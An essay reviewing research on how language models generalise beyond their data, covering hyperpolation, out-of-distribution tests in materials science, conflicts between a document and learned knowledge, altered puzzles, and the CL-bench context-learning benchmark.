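The philosopher Toby Ord (2024), in *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation*, argues that interpolation and extrapolation leave out a third possibility, which he calls hyperpolation. It means going beyond the data in a direction in which the data never varied. Suppose someone measured all four velite resistances at normal air pressure, and we ask for the rod's resistance at 10 °C under heavy pressure. The readings include 10 °C, but the pressure never varied, so answering requires hyperpolation rather than extrapolation in the usual sense.

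His definition uses the affine hull, which allows negative weights as long as all the weights add up to 1. For the velite readings, described by temperature and pressure, the affine hull is the whole line of temperatures at normal pressure.

| Term | Where the new case lies | Velite example |
|---|---|---|
| Interpolation | Inside the convex hull | 25 °C, normal pressure |
| Extrapolation | Outside the convex hull but inside the affine hull | 100 °C, normal pressure |
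| Hyperpolation | Outside both | 10 °C, high pressure |

It seems hopeless to predict anything in a direction with no data, but Ord shows that it is sometimes possible. Suppose scientists have measured a wavy curve along a line and found that its formula is

f(x) = cos(√(x² + 400))

The number 400 is odd. It is also 20², so the curve could be what one sees 20 units from the centre of a pattern on a surface:

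f(x, y) = cos(√(x² + y²))

The expression √(x² + y²) is the distance r from the centre, so the formula simplifies to cos(r), which describes circular ripples like those on a pond. The scientists measured along a line that missed the centre. The formula for the whole surface is simpler than the formula for that slice, and we can now predict the height at points nobody has measured, such as the centre, where it is cos(0) = 1. In another of Ord's examples, a lamp casts light on a wall, and the edge of the light is a hyperbola. The simplest explanation for this curve is a cone of light.

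Ord acknowledges that infinitely many surfaces contain the measured curve. The guess is still reasonable because it removes an unexplained constant and because the line crosses the ripples at many distances and angles. If the surface were more complicated than the slice, we would have little hope of finding it.

The velite law also has unexplained constants, 120 and 20, but replacing them with variables doesn't reveal anything simpler, so the readings alone give no idea of how pressure would affect resistance. Predicting the resistance of a rod twice as long is also hyperpolation, because the document covers only one rod. Still, anyone who has studied physics can do it, since doubling the length of a uniform rod doubles its resistance, giving 240/(T + 20). A language model could apply the same textbook rule from its training data, so the answer is hyperpolation only relative to the document.

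Ord describes a similar case, in which models take one photograph and generate video of the seconds that follow. A photograph contains no variation over time, so the output is a hyperpolation of the input. But developers trained these models on many films, each showing a first frame and what came next, and Ord presumes that the models learned mostly by interpolating and extrapolating from those. He distinguishes learning a generalisation from learning to generalise. Similarly, a language model explaining a new document has already had much practice at explaining documents.

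In 2024, Ord suspected that weak hyperpolation kept generative AI from fundamental creativity. As evidence, he mentioned the apparent lack of new results in mathematics or science from such models. He also connected hyperpolation with Boden's transformational creativity, which can add dimensions to a way of thinking. AI systems solved open problems in 2026, so the lack of new results no longer supports his suspicion. It is harder to say whether any of those solutions counts as hyperpolation, because nobody has a list of the dimensions of earlier mathematics.

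The strict definition is also fragile, because one training example slightly off the line widens the affine hull. What was hyperpolation then counts as extrapolation, even though the model may learn almost nothing from that example. Ord leaves open how much a few such examples help. Trillions of varied tokens will include stray examples in most directions, so "hyperpolation" is easier to apply to a small dataset or a document than to a model's entire training data.

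### Are most tests of "new" cases really new?

Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024), in *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, examined the effect of choosing out-of-distribution tests by intuition. Their models predict a material's formation energy, which is roughly how much energy its elements absorb or release when they combine. For each test, they removed a whole group of materials from the training data, such as everything containing magnesium, and tested the model on that group. They did this for more than 700 groups in three databases, defined by element, row or column of the periodic table, or crystal symmetry.

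Most of these tests were easy. The researchers scored predictions with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. When they removed one element at a time, their best model, a neural network that represents a crystal as a graph of atoms, scored above 0.95 for 85% of the elements. A much simpler method based on decision trees did so for 68%.

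To find out why, Li and colleagues separated two meanings of "out of distribution". A test set is statistically out of distribution if its materials differ from the training set in some attribute, such as which elements they contain. It is representationally out of distribution if its materials fall outside the region that the training data cover in the model's internal representation. They projected these representations onto two dimensions and measured how densely the training data covered each test material's position.

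| Materials removed from training | Share of them in well-covered regions |
|---|---|
| Containing magnesium | 76% |
| Containing any element from row 5 of the periodic table | 93% |
| Containing five or more elements | 92% |
| Containing oxygen | 13% |
| Containing hydrogen | 13% |

The group of materials with five or more elements is a test of new combinations. Other researchers had presented success on such materials as an ability that emerges in large models. Li and colleagues found that the error on this group was lower than on an ordinary random test set, and that it fell steadily rather than suddenly with more data. They attribute this to the test mostly measuring interpolation. Critics of the earlier claim had argued that one can infer the interactions among many elements from those among fewer, much as one can add up the effects of drugs that don't interfere with each other.

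Predictions failed mainly for compounds containing hydrogen, fluorine or oxygen. An analysis traced the errors chiefly to chemistry rather than unusual crystal structures. The relationship between composition and energy was different for these elements, so p(y | x), in the terms used above, had changed. Adding more of the usual training data could then make predictions worse. In the largest database, increasing the hydrogen-free training set from 10,000 to a million materials made the error on hydrogen compounds about five times larger, because the model became more strongly biased towards the relationship that held for other elements. In another database, the best model overestimated the energies of oxygen compounds but still ranked them well, with a correlation of 0.9 between predicted and true values.

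The map reduces high-dimensional data to two dimensions, which Balestriero and colleagues had shown can make cases look better covered than they are. The percentages also depend on the threshold for "well covered". But errors do fall on average as coverage on the map rises, though individual errors don't follow it exactly. In the oxygen test, the few well-covered materials had an R² above 0.9, while the rest were close to 0. So the finding that many apparently hard tests are easy seems sound for these models, even if the exact percentages are uncertain.

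The study did not run this analysis on out-of-distribution tests of chatbots, so it doesn't show that most of those are easy too. One of the models it tested was a language model that read text descriptions of crystals, and it did worst on most of the missing elements. Li and colleagues suggest that this was because it received each element's name as an arbitrary token. The other models received properties such as an element's position in the periodic table, which put a missing element among its neighbours. A general chatbot has read about magnesium in other contexts, so it may well be able to place it. "Velite" is an extreme case of a missing name, but the document immediately calls it an alloy and describes it in ohms and degrees. Most questions about it are therefore close to material that the training data covers very well, except for the question of which direction its resistance changes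 in.

### The Novelty Horizon

Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua (2026), in *The Novelty Horizon, H_N*, use the convex hull to argue for a general limit. They place a task beyond a language model's "Novelty Horizon", where the model can't reliably do it, if at least one of three conditions holds:

- The task requires an output outside the convex hull of the training data.
- It requires causal reasoning that the model's learned correlations don't encode.
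- It concerns something that first became available after the training data ended.

They predict that performance collapses beyond this horizon, and that larger models, more data and better prompts won't help. A language model could get past it only with fundamental changes, such as a connection to a physics simulator.

Their test used a circuit with three diodes, components that let current through mainly in one direction, for which they had real measurements from earlier work. They asked GPT-5.2 to write a program that would generate ten minutes of such data. They gave it only the circuit's ratings in one case and the full experimental procedure in the other. With a 2.5-volt supply, the averages were as follows.

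| Source of the data | Voltage | Current |
|---|---|---|
| Real measurements | 0.91 V | 8.5 A |
| Program written from the ratings | 2.50 V | 50.0 A |
| Program written from the full procedure | 0.05 V | 4.9 A |

The generated data are clearly wrong, and their random noise doesn't resemble a real sensor's. When Kimuya and colleagues had the model write the numbers directly, without a program, the results were also implausible.

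The result that Kimuya and colleagues find most striking is weaker than it looks. Resistance differs from voltage divided by current by only about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ ohms in the generated data, compared with about 0.006 ohms in the real data. They conclude that the model doesn't understand that instruments measure voltage and current separately, each with its own noise. But they asked the model in both prompts to compute the resistance. They report that the program written from the ratings added separate noise to the voltage and the current and then divided one by the other, so the match is exact because the program did the division correctly. The power figures in the real data match voltage times current just as perfectly, so the same reasoning would make the real experiment look fake.

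Kimuya and colleagues never compute the hull, and they describe its space only as "an appropriate vector space". If the space records tokens and positions, every new sentence is beyond the horizon, including the many that models get right. In a compressed space, most new cases might be inside it. The causal condition has a similar problem. Without a way to check what a model's correlations encode, one can apply the condition only after seeing the model fail.

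Kimuya and colleagues place voltages below 0.3 volts inside the horizon, because Ohm's law is enough to describe the circuit there, and they expected the model to do reasonably well in that range. The program written from the full procedure put all its readings in that range and still failed. Its current tended to fall as the voltage rose, which is impossible for a simple resistor. They interpret this as a sign that the model's grasp is superficial, and they may be right. But if the model fails on both sides of the boundary, the experiment gives no evidence that the boundary is where they put it.

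The study also covers only one type of model and one circuit. It had no familiar circuit for comparison, and no engineer tried the same prompts. An engineer who had never run the experiment would also have had to make up the sensor's noise. The study does give a good reason not to accept a model's invented numbers as measurements, and a fair example of GPT-5.2 writing a bad simulation of an unusual circuit.

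In their conclusion, Kimuya and colleagues back away from the claim that language models can never generate new data, and instead report "strong limitations" on tasks that meet their conditions. Even this weaker claim is hard to accept for the condition about time. Read literally, that condition covers any proof that nobody had found when a model's training data ended, and AI systems produced several such proofs in 2026.

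## Why do models fail when a text contradicts what they learned?

When the context and a model's learned knowledge agree, it hardly matters which one the model uses to answer. They conflict in the velite document, which reports a resistance that falls with heat, whereas an ordinary metal's resistance rises.

Some invented numbers illustrate how the familiar answer can win even against fairly good evidence. Suppose that resistance rises with temperature in 999 alloys out of 1,000 and falls in the remaining one. Before anyone reads the document, the odds are then 999 to 1 that velite's resistance rises. Suppose also that a report of a fall is 100 times likelier if the resistance really falls than if it rises and someone mixed up the columns. Bayes' rule divides the odds by 100:

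999 / 100 ≈ 10

The odds are still about 10 to 1 that velite's resistance rises. A second, independent report of the same quality would reverse them, to about 10 to 1 for a fall. If the odds had started at 9 to 1, a single report would have reversed them, to about 11 to 1 for a fall.

A network may not compute anything like this, but the illustration suggests that well-known facts should be harder to override than obscure ones, and that better evidence should override more of them. The calculation estimates how velite really behaves. The mistake is using that estimate to answer a question about what the document reports. The other 999 alloys are irrelevant to that question, and the answer is "it falls".

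### Heads that favour one source

Some attention heads promote the remembered answer and others promote the answer in the context. *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024) scored every head by how much it contributed to each answer. It called the top 5% for the remembered answer memory heads and the top 5% for the context answer context heads. Both kinds appeared in the middle and late layers, and the paper concluded that the conflict arises where their outputs meet.

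*Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) found that heads can switch between the memory and context roles. It compared bare false statements with coherent passages supporting a false answer. Half of the most influential context heads for the bare statements had the reverse effect on the coherent passages, where they promoted the remembered answer. A head's role therefore depends partly on the text, so a repair such as switching off the memory heads may help a model follow one kind of document but have the opposite effect on another.

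Feed-forward layers, the blocks of neurons between the attention layers, also contribute. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) cites experiments that traced unfaithful answers to attention heads failing to retain what they had picked up from the context, and to feed-forward layers adding too much learned knowledge. It is less clear which neurons matter. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2025) reports that removing most of the neurons in the layers examined barely changed a model's predictions, which contradicts the common assumption that those neurons hold most of the knowledge.

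The timing is more consistent across model families. Fouilhé and colleagues tracked the remembered answer and the context's answer layer by layer, and in every family neither had a decisive lead until the second half of the network.

### How often does the remembered fact win?

Two well-known experiments seemed to give opposite results. Longpre and colleagues (2021) replaced the correct name in a passage with a wrong one, and their models still gave the answer they had learned about 47% of the time. Jian Xie and colleagues (2024) wrote fluent passages supporting a wrong answer, and their models adopted it about 96% of the time.

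Jeripity Venkata argues that researchers have been comparing three different situations, or "regimes":

- The model sees a document and nothing else brings its own answer into play. The quality of the document should matter most.
- The model has already given its own answer when the document arrives. What should matter most is how well it knows the fact.
- The instructions name the source to use, and this should outweigh everything else.

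The 2021 and 2024 experiments both belong to the first regime, so the proposed explanation for their different results is how coherent the passages are. When one name is swapped, the rest of the passage still fits the original person and a model can detect the mismatch, whereas a passage written for the wrong answer contains no mismatch to detect.

To test the framework, Jeripity Venkata asked five models 450 factual questions, mostly about films and other creative works, each accompanied by one sentence asserting a wrong answer. The table gives the percentage of answers that followed the false sentence. The last two columns come from a subset of 100 questions.

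| Model | Sentence alone | After the model gave its own answer | Told to use only the document | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99 | 85 | 100 | 8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98 | 84 | 100 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98 | 96 | 100 | 12 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96 | 53 | 100 | 71 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85 | 73 | 100 | 51 |

The instructions mattered most by far, but how well known the fact was also mattered, much as the Bayesian illustration suggests. After giving its own answer, Claude switched to the false one for 95% of obscure subjects but only 72% of famous ones. Gemini hardly varied, and seems to follow the document unless instructed otherwise.

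In some cases it was reasonable for Llama not to follow the text, because the randomly generated sentences were implausible. One named an Assyrian king from about 1800 BCE as the father of the American senator Rand Paul.

The framework is useful, but the experiment doesn't test its explanation of the older disagreement. Every false sentence was a flat assertion, so coherence never varied. The paper also overstates the gap as 49 percentage points, by subtracting the rate at which models ignored the document in one study from the rate at which they followed it in the other. If every answer that wasn't the learned one followed the document, the gap is 96 minus 53, or 43 points.

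Fouilhé and colleagues come closer to a direct test. When they replaced a bare false statement with a coherent passage, the document's answer became more probable in all 31 of their models, by a median of 19 points. Coherence helps, but it may not explain the whole gap, since the models of 2021 were also very different from those of 2024.

Also, some of these questions involve no conflict. With no document, GPT-5.5 answered only 62% of the 450 questions correctly, and DeepSeek answered 40%. A model that never learned who directed an obscure film has little basis for rejecting the name in the text. Fouilhé and colleagues found the same problem in small models, which rarely contradicted false statements about who wrote a book because they hadn't learned who the author was. In their tests, larger models tended to rely more on memory, partly because they had learned more facts.

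Their other results make it hard to give a single figure for how often models ignore a document. They used prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London" followed by a question about Poland's capital. Rewording the question could change how often a model gave the remembered answer by 80 percentage points or more. In one small model, adding an irrelevant paragraph about plant cells between the false statement and the question raised the share of answers that followed the statement from 29% to 93%. The same paragraph lowered that share in some other model families.

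Invented conflicts may also misrepresent ordinary use. Augenstein reports that they exaggerate how often models reject a document, because search systems seldom retrieve documents that contradict a model so bluntly. Her group also found that facts that never change were easier to override than facts that change regularly. The simple Bayesian picture doesn't predict this, since one would expect a model to be surest of the permanent facts. Jeripity Venkata looked for a similar effect, using the number of edits to each subject's entry in the database Wikidata, and found none. Nearly all the facts in that test were stable, so the two results may be compatible.

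### Replacing the names in a real document

In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when a model has to reason from a whole document, rather than give a single fact such as a capital city. They took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics, such as the Apollo programme, and wrote 12 questions about each. They then made ten fictitious versions of every document, with invented people, places, dates and numbers. Rules kept each version consistent, so that figures still added up to their totals and lifespans stayed realistic. The reasoning needed for each question therefore stayed the same. Fifteen people spent about 200 hours checking and correcting the AI-drafted material.

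All nine models did worse on the fictitious documents. The accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of them, fell from 95.67% to 92.30%, which means it made 1.78 times as many errors. Losses were larger, at 6.5 to 8.1 points, on reasoning questions whose answers changed with the replacements. Within that group, accuracy usually fell most on questions that required inference rather than arithmetic or dates.

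The models' wrong answers were rarely facts about the real Apollo programme. When a model got a reasoning question about a fictitious document wrong, its answer matched the real-world one only 1% to 3% of the time. It seems more likely that the models lacked help from memory than that memory misled them. Learned knowledge gives a model a second way to reach the answer, or a way to notice a mistake, only when the document is real.

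Unfamiliar names could also make a text harder to follow, but then models should do worse even on questions whose answers stayed the same. Only three of the nine models did significantly worse at reasoning on those questions. Tighidet and colleagues do not determine the mechanism.

A wholly invented document contradicts little of what a model has learned, since a space programme that never existed has no true launch date. Contradictions arise when a document mixes real and invented details. In the partly altered documents, accuracy fell as the share of replaced details rose towards 50%, then partly recovered as the documents became entirely fictitious. This suggests that, for at least some tasks, models find partly familiar documents harder than completely unfamiliar ones.

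### A drop of 0.05 points, or 0.18

*Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues, September 2026) found almost no such effect. The researchers gave nine open-weight models short records, each linking a subject to a fact, such as a battle to its date, and asked for sentences stating their contents. Some records were true, some had real but wrong names and dates, and others had fictional ones. The facts came from Czech and Slovak local knowledge, and the models wrote in English, Czech, Slovak and Upper Sorbian, a language with about 25,000 speakers.

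Another language model, Kimi K3, rated each output's faithfulness to its record from 1 to 5. Outputs based on false records scored only 0.049 points lower than those based on true ones. When DeepSeek V4 Pro rated the same outputs, the difference was 0.177, more than three times as large. A researcher who had used only DeepSeek could have reported a clear conflict effect.

Kochelka and colleagues had good reason to prefer Kimi. They scored 108 outputs by hand that they had not used to tune the judges' instructions. Kimi's agreement with these scores was 0.71 and DeepSeek's was 0.35, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. But across all the outputs that people had scored, Kimi's scores were higher than the human scores by 0.35 points for true records and 0.16 for false ones. The gap between those two figures is about four times the reported effect, so the effect could come entirely from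 the judge.

The large models apparently had little trouble restating things they took to be wrong. They scored 4.92 for faithfulness on records they had themselves classed as false and 4.94 on those they had classed as true. The choice of obscure local facts therefore doesn't seem to be enough to explain the result, even though a model can't be in conflict with a fact it never learned, and the best model could sort the records into true, false and fictional only 54% of the time.

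There were exceptions. When a record dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013, Llama 4 Scout wrote the true date, 1620. It also rejected 1848 as the release date of an album by the singer Karel Kryl, because Kryl had not been born yet.

The findings of MemoReason and this study are largely compatible. Restating a short record requires little more than copying and grammar, while most of MemoReason's questions require a model to combine details from a longer text. Scores on a five-point scale can also hide a few serious errors among thousands of good outputs. The evidence so far suggests that contradiction does little harm when large models restate a short text, but rather more when they have to reason from it.

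### What does the text say, and what is true?

Llama's correction of the battle's date was a failure because the instructions said to keep every value exactly as given. In other circumstances the correction would have been helpful, because people don't want a model to believe everything in its context, which may include a forged document, a typing error or an instruction planted by an attacker.

The right answer depends on what the question asks. A document might claim that heating copper lowers its resistance, which is false for ordinary copper, while the velite document reports the same behaviour for an alloy nobody has studied before.

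| Question | What should decide the answer | Good answer |
|---|---|---|
| What does the document say about copper? | The document | It says the resistance falls |
| Does copper's resistance fall when heated? | Mostly learned knowledge | No, although the document says so |
| Does velite's resistance fall when heated? | Both | The document reports a fall in one rod. That would be unusual for a metal, so it is worth checking |

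A model that answers "it rises" to the first question has misreported the text, even though the answer is true of copper. A test that doesn't make clear whether the model should report what the text says or what is true will either penalise the model for rightly rejecting a false claim or reward it for accepting one.

Jeripity Venkata's results suggest that Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini can separate what a document says from what they learned in training when the instructions are explicit. They followed the false sentence every time when told to use only the document, and no more than 12% of the time when told to use their own knowledge. DeepSeek and Llama also followed the first instruction, but they still used the false sentence for at least half of the questions when told to use their own knowledge.

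When a model chooses one source over another, the reader often also needs to know that the sources disagree, as the answer about velite shows. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) tests for this with questions that all five of its models repeatedly answer correctly without an added text. It then adds a text supporting a wrong option and checks whether the model mentions the conflict in its answer or its reasoning. This is a better test than counting which source the model followed, because it can distinguish a model that noticed the contradiction from one that didn't.

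Models also fail when they defer too much to the context. Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026), in *How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?*, added a wrong suggestion from the user to a set of probability problems. When the suggestion came with a faulty argument that another model had written, accuracy fell by an average of 34% relative to the same problems without the suggestion. The correct answers were provable, so the models had no good reason to defer.

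### Familiar problems with a change

Scepticism doesn't excuse a model's errors on an altered puzzle, because a puzzle contains no claim about the world that the model could reasonably doubt. The rules are the ones given in the text, so a model that solves the usual version has answered a different question.

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) made this kind of test well known. It gave models such as GPT-4 familiar tasks with unfamiliar rules, for example addition in base 9, where 5 + 6 is written 12. The models did much worse than with the usual rules, but often better than chance. Those models are now several generations old, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

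A recent example is a reversed version of the Monty Hall problem. In the original, a contestant picks one of three doors, hoping for a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door with a goat behind it and lets the contestant switch doors. Switching wins two times out of three.

In the version by Avena and colleagues, the doors hide a car and two sheep. One sheep belongs to a billionaire who would pay a lot to get it back, so the contestant wants this "golden" sheep instead of the car. The host can't tell the sheep apart. After the contestant picks a door, the host opens another door that hides a sheep, choosing at random if there are two, and reveals the ordinary sheep. Should the contestant switch?

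| Behind the chosen door | Chance at the start | Chance that the host then shows the ordinary sheep | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden sheep | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Ordinary sheep | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Car | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |

Staying wins in the first case and switching wins in the last, so the odds are 2 to 1 in favour of staying. Several models still recommended switching, the famous answer to the original puzzle. Avena and colleagues don't say which models.

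The puzzle is one of 20 counterintuitive problems that researchers gave to eight pairs of models, with and without step-by-step reasoning. The average score was 0.59, against 0.96 on 50 ordinary exercises from a university textbook. That gap doesn't prove that the models were reciting, because counterintuitive problems may be harder for them, as they are for people. Stronger evidence comes from comparing well-known paradoxes with disguised versions that have the same structure. The models were almost perfect on most of the originals, but their scores fell by over 20% on average when the story changed. The disguises were imperfect, since some of the stronger models recognised the source.

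*BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) has 100 questions, in 20 categories, in which the usual advice is wrong for an obvious reason. In one, someone has to choose whether to walk or sail to a repair dock 100 metres away to get a boat repaired. Walking normally makes sense over that distance, but the boat has to be at the dock.

| Model | Correct answers on BrainBench |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.7% |
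| GPT-5.4 with extended thinking | 74.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking | 80.3% |

Tang describes the questions as trivially easy for people but has no formal human baseline. Every model failed the same three questions on every run, which could mean that the models share a weakness or that the answer key is debatable. The paper is inconsistent about how many times Tang asked each question. It reports ten runs, but also 300 responses per model, which would be three runs of 100 questions. The percentages for individual categories only make sense with three runs.

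Instructions can also conflict with what a model learned. *Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) tests this with 1,012 requests, half in English and half in Chinese, that go against the usual patterns in training data. Some ask for deliberate spelling mistakes, code without comments, or ten pieces of advice with no list or paragraph breaks. The best model tested, OpenAI's o3 at its high reasoning setting, scored 75.7% in English, and the worst scored 30.4%.

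One of the eight types of request gives the model a passage containing a falsehood, for example that H.G. Wells wrote *The Hound of the Baskervilles*, and requires an answer based only on the passage. Models did fairly well on this type, with English scores from 46% to 85%. But the type also seems to include other unusual constraints, such as adding the letter "b" to every word, so the scores don't measure only whether models accept a false text.

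The other type uses faulty questions. In one, two workshops assemble 36 and 40 televisions a day, and the model is asked to choose the total after 20 days from 1,516, 1,517, 1,518 and 1,519. The total is 1,520, so a good response points out that none of the options is right. On such questions in English, Claude 4 Opus with extended thinking scored 30% and o3 scored 57%. On a similar problem, Claude calculated the correct answer and identified it as missing from the options, but still chose a wrong one.

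In an even simpler failure, the question stated that a car weighed 1,500 kilograms, listed its speed, drag and acceleration, and then asked for its weight. Claude solved an equation of motion and answered "approximately 91 kg". The task only required extracting the stated weight, but it looked like a physics exercise.

*The Illusion of What If* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can keep to a false premise through a long explanation. Its benchmark, WhatIfBench, has 220 questions, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never caught on. The questions have no single right answer, so a judge model checks whether the response supports each causal step and how well it covers a list of requirements. GPT-5.5 did best with 64.6 out of 100, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 59.1, and the other four models scored between 52 and 56.

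Most of the lost points had little to do with learned facts. Among answers scoring below 60, missing or unsupported causal steps were the most common fault for every model. Drifting from the premise affected 14.5% of these low-scoring answers from GPT-5.5 and 30% to 39% of those from the other models. The ranking calls for some caution because the judge, GPT-5.4, came from the same developer as the winner. However, the judge's scores correlated well with human scores, at 0.83, compared with 0.94 between people.

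Small models trained on a narrow set of problems show this habit most strongly. Bao, Fu and Witbrock (2025), in *Conflict-Aware Fusion*, tested three such models on logic problems built from one template. All three solved every standard problem, but their accuracy fell to between 25% and 30% when the researchers deleted a rule that the conclusion depended on. GPT-4o scored 82% on the altered problems. The small models also scored zero on problems with contradictory premises, but those scores depend on the paper's convention that every conclusion counts as false once the premises conflict.

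### What newer models and longer reasoning have fixed

Newer models avoid many of the older failures. GPT-5.4 scored 31 percentage points higher on BrainBench than GPT-4o, which had scored zero on questions like the one about the boat. Avena and colleagues found that the latest models no longer fell for the classic psychological tests that had fooled earlier ones. They suspect that the models now recognise the tests, and the drop in performance on disguised versions supports this to some extent. When a model is plainly told to use only the document, even a flat falsehood about a famous film no longer seems to cause errors, at least in a prompt of a few sentences.

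Longer reasoning helps with some conflicts more than others. It made a clear difference on the counterintuitive probability problems, where GPT-5.4 with reasoning scored highest, at 0.84. It did not clearly protect models against wrong suggestions. On Inverse IFEval, the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B-A22B, a model from Alibaba, scored 54% in English, compared with 40% for the ordinary version. On BrainBench, extended thinking added only about 3 points. Tang reports that it lowered scores in some categories and attributes this to "overthinking". But each category has only five questions, so a 20-point drop across three runs is only three answers out of 15.

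MemoReason gives the clearest evidence that more reasoning can raise accuracy without removing the dependence on familiar content. Tighidet and colleagues compared two versions of the small model OLMo 3, and the version that reasons step by step did 15.0 points better on reasoning questions about real documents and 12.6 points better on the fictitious ones. They also varied the reasoning effort of GPT-OSS-20B:

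| Reasoning effort | Real documents | Fictitious documents | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90.75% | 87.65% | 3.10 |
| Medium | 94.25% | 89.90% | 4.35 |
| High | 92.67% | 88.31% | 4.36 |

Medium effort gave the best results on both kinds of document, and no setting closed the gap.

Many of the remaining failures seem to come from unreliability rather than missing ability. *Inverse IFEval* sampled 32 answers to each request and kept the best, and four of the five models tested this way scored close to 90 or higher. This doesn't help someone who asks once and can't tell whether the answer is a good one. On BrainBench, Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking was right 80% of the time, but it was right on every run for only 74% of the questions.

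## Can a model find a rule that the document does not state?

With the velite document, checking a temperature against the stated 2.5-ohm limit is application, while working out the unstated law R = 120/(T + 20) from the readings is induction.

CL-bench, a test from Tencent and Fudan University, includes both kinds of task, and models fail most of it. When Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) released the test in February, ten models averaged 17.2%, and GPT-5.1 came first with 23.7%. In July, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification*, reached 28.1%, the best result up to then, by having GPT-5.1 list a document's requirements before answering. LLM Stats' tracking page, *CL-bench*, lists the newer MiniMax M3 at 20.5%. None of these scores comes from the strongest models of late 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

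### What CL-bench asks

The test has 500 contexts, made up of material such as manuals, rulebooks and experimental data, and 1,899 tasks about them. A context averages 10,400 tokens, and writing one with its tasks took experts about 20 hours. They used three methods to keep models from answering out of learned knowledge:

- They invented material, such as the legal system of a fictional country.
- They altered real material, for example by changing a historical event or a mathematical definition, which can create a knowledge conflict.
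- They chose material too recent or too specialised to appear much in training data.

The tasks have an average of 16.6 yes-or-no criteria each, called rubrics. GPT-5.1 judges the answers, and a task counts as solved only if its answer meets every rubric.

One context documents the software for a fleet of delivery drones. A user asks for an urgent delivery of hazardous material in gusting wind, and demands that the safety checks be skipped with force_launch_override(), a function that does not exist. Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused to use it and offered an alternative, but left out the documented request for airspace clearance and did not fill in the drone's number or the destination. It met only two of the four rubrics, so it got no credit.

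Without the documents, a model solved less than 1% of the tasks. This is good evidence that the tasks depend on the documents, though it is a little weaker than it looks, because under the strict grading a model that met half of the rubrics from memory would also have scored zero.

### What a score of 23.7% means

If a model has the same chance p of meeting each rubric, and failing one doesn't make it more likely to fail another, then its chance of solving a task with 16.6 rubrics is p^16.6.

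| Chance of meeting each rubric | Chance of meeting all of them |
|---|---|
| 99% | 85% |
| 95% | 43% |
| 90% | 17% |
| 76% | 1% |

A model that met each rubric 90% of the time would therefore get about the average CL-bench score, but the published rate is lower. Zhong and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 met 76.0% of the rubrics and still solved 22.6% of the tasks, compared with the 1% predicted in the table.

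The assumptions behind the table must therefore be wrong. Failures seem to cluster, so the model gets some answers entirely right and others wrong in several ways. Tasks also have different numbers of rubrics, which raises the average chance of success. At 76% per rubric, a task with 5 rubrics has a 25% chance of success and a task with 28 has almost none, for an average of 13%. If both tasks had the average of 16.5 rubrics, the chance would be 1%.

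Zhong and colleagues describe most of the failures as near misses, which seems too generous. GPT-5.1 missed about 7,600 rubrics across about 1,470 failed tasks, or roughly five per task, and someone who asked for a drone launch procedure might not consider an answer with five mistakes a near miss. Only 281 tasks failed by a single rubric, and counting all of those as solved would raise the score to about 37%. Results are similar for a much smaller model, Qwen3.5-4B. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *ContextGuard* that 48.3% of that model's failed tasks missed at most three rubrics and 72.6% missed at most five.

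Some failures have little to do with understanding the document. Between 33% and 46% of each model's failed answers contained a format error, such as ignoring a required layout. For GPT-5.1 the figure was 35%, so about 65% of its failures had no format error at all. Dou and colleagues also classed 55% of its failures as ignoring something in the context and 62% as misusing it. (The categories overlap.)

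The judge makes mistakes too. If it wrongly rejected one in every hundred rubrics that an answer met, a perfect answer would still fail about 15% of the time, as the first row of the table shows. When people checked 100 of the judge's assessments, they agreed with more than 90%. This is a decent record, but with these errors even a flawless model probably wouldn't score 100%.

### Stated rules that the question doesn't mention

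Zhong and colleagues sorted the rubrics by what they check. About 23% check the content of an answer, and 55% check whether it follows a local rule, such as one on procedure, format or special cases. The rest are ambiguous. In their example of a local rule, a model has to log anomalies in a stream of events, and the document requires a particular warning label whenever an event number is missing. A model that detects the gap but leaves out the label fails.

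Tencent's *Hy3 preview* says the company built CL-bench from its own business scenarios, which may be why so many rubrics concern procedures.

Few of these local rules require induction. The document states 72% of them explicitly, and most of the others appear in its validation requirements. But only 23% can be inferred from the user's question, so the model usually has to identify the relevant rule without a cue from the user. For example, "Is it allowed to run the velite rod at 30 °C?" points to the 2.5-ohm limit. If the user instead asks, "Write a schedule for running the rod from 10 to 40 °C", the model could produce a neat schedule that breaks the limit, because nothing in the request points to it.

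The method that reached 28.1% makes this step explicit. GPT-5.1 first lists requirements from the document, then answers, checks the answer against the list, and fixes what fails. Giving it a list from a different task lowered its score to between 19.8% and 22.0%, so the gain depends on having the right requirements and not just on extra work. The lists at least partly covered 94% of the rubrics that the researchers could classify. Of the rubrics that the model still failed, 83% were on its own list, so in most of these failures it had found the rule but not followed it.

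Twelve other methods, several of which help a model search or reorganise the document, scored between 19.0% and 23.3%, compared with 22.6% for a plain request. Zhong and colleagues state that every method ran on all 1,899 tasks, but the twelve scores match a sample of 300 tasks. In one category, the scores are all multiples of 1/33. Differences of a point or two are therefore weak evidence that one of these methods is better than another.

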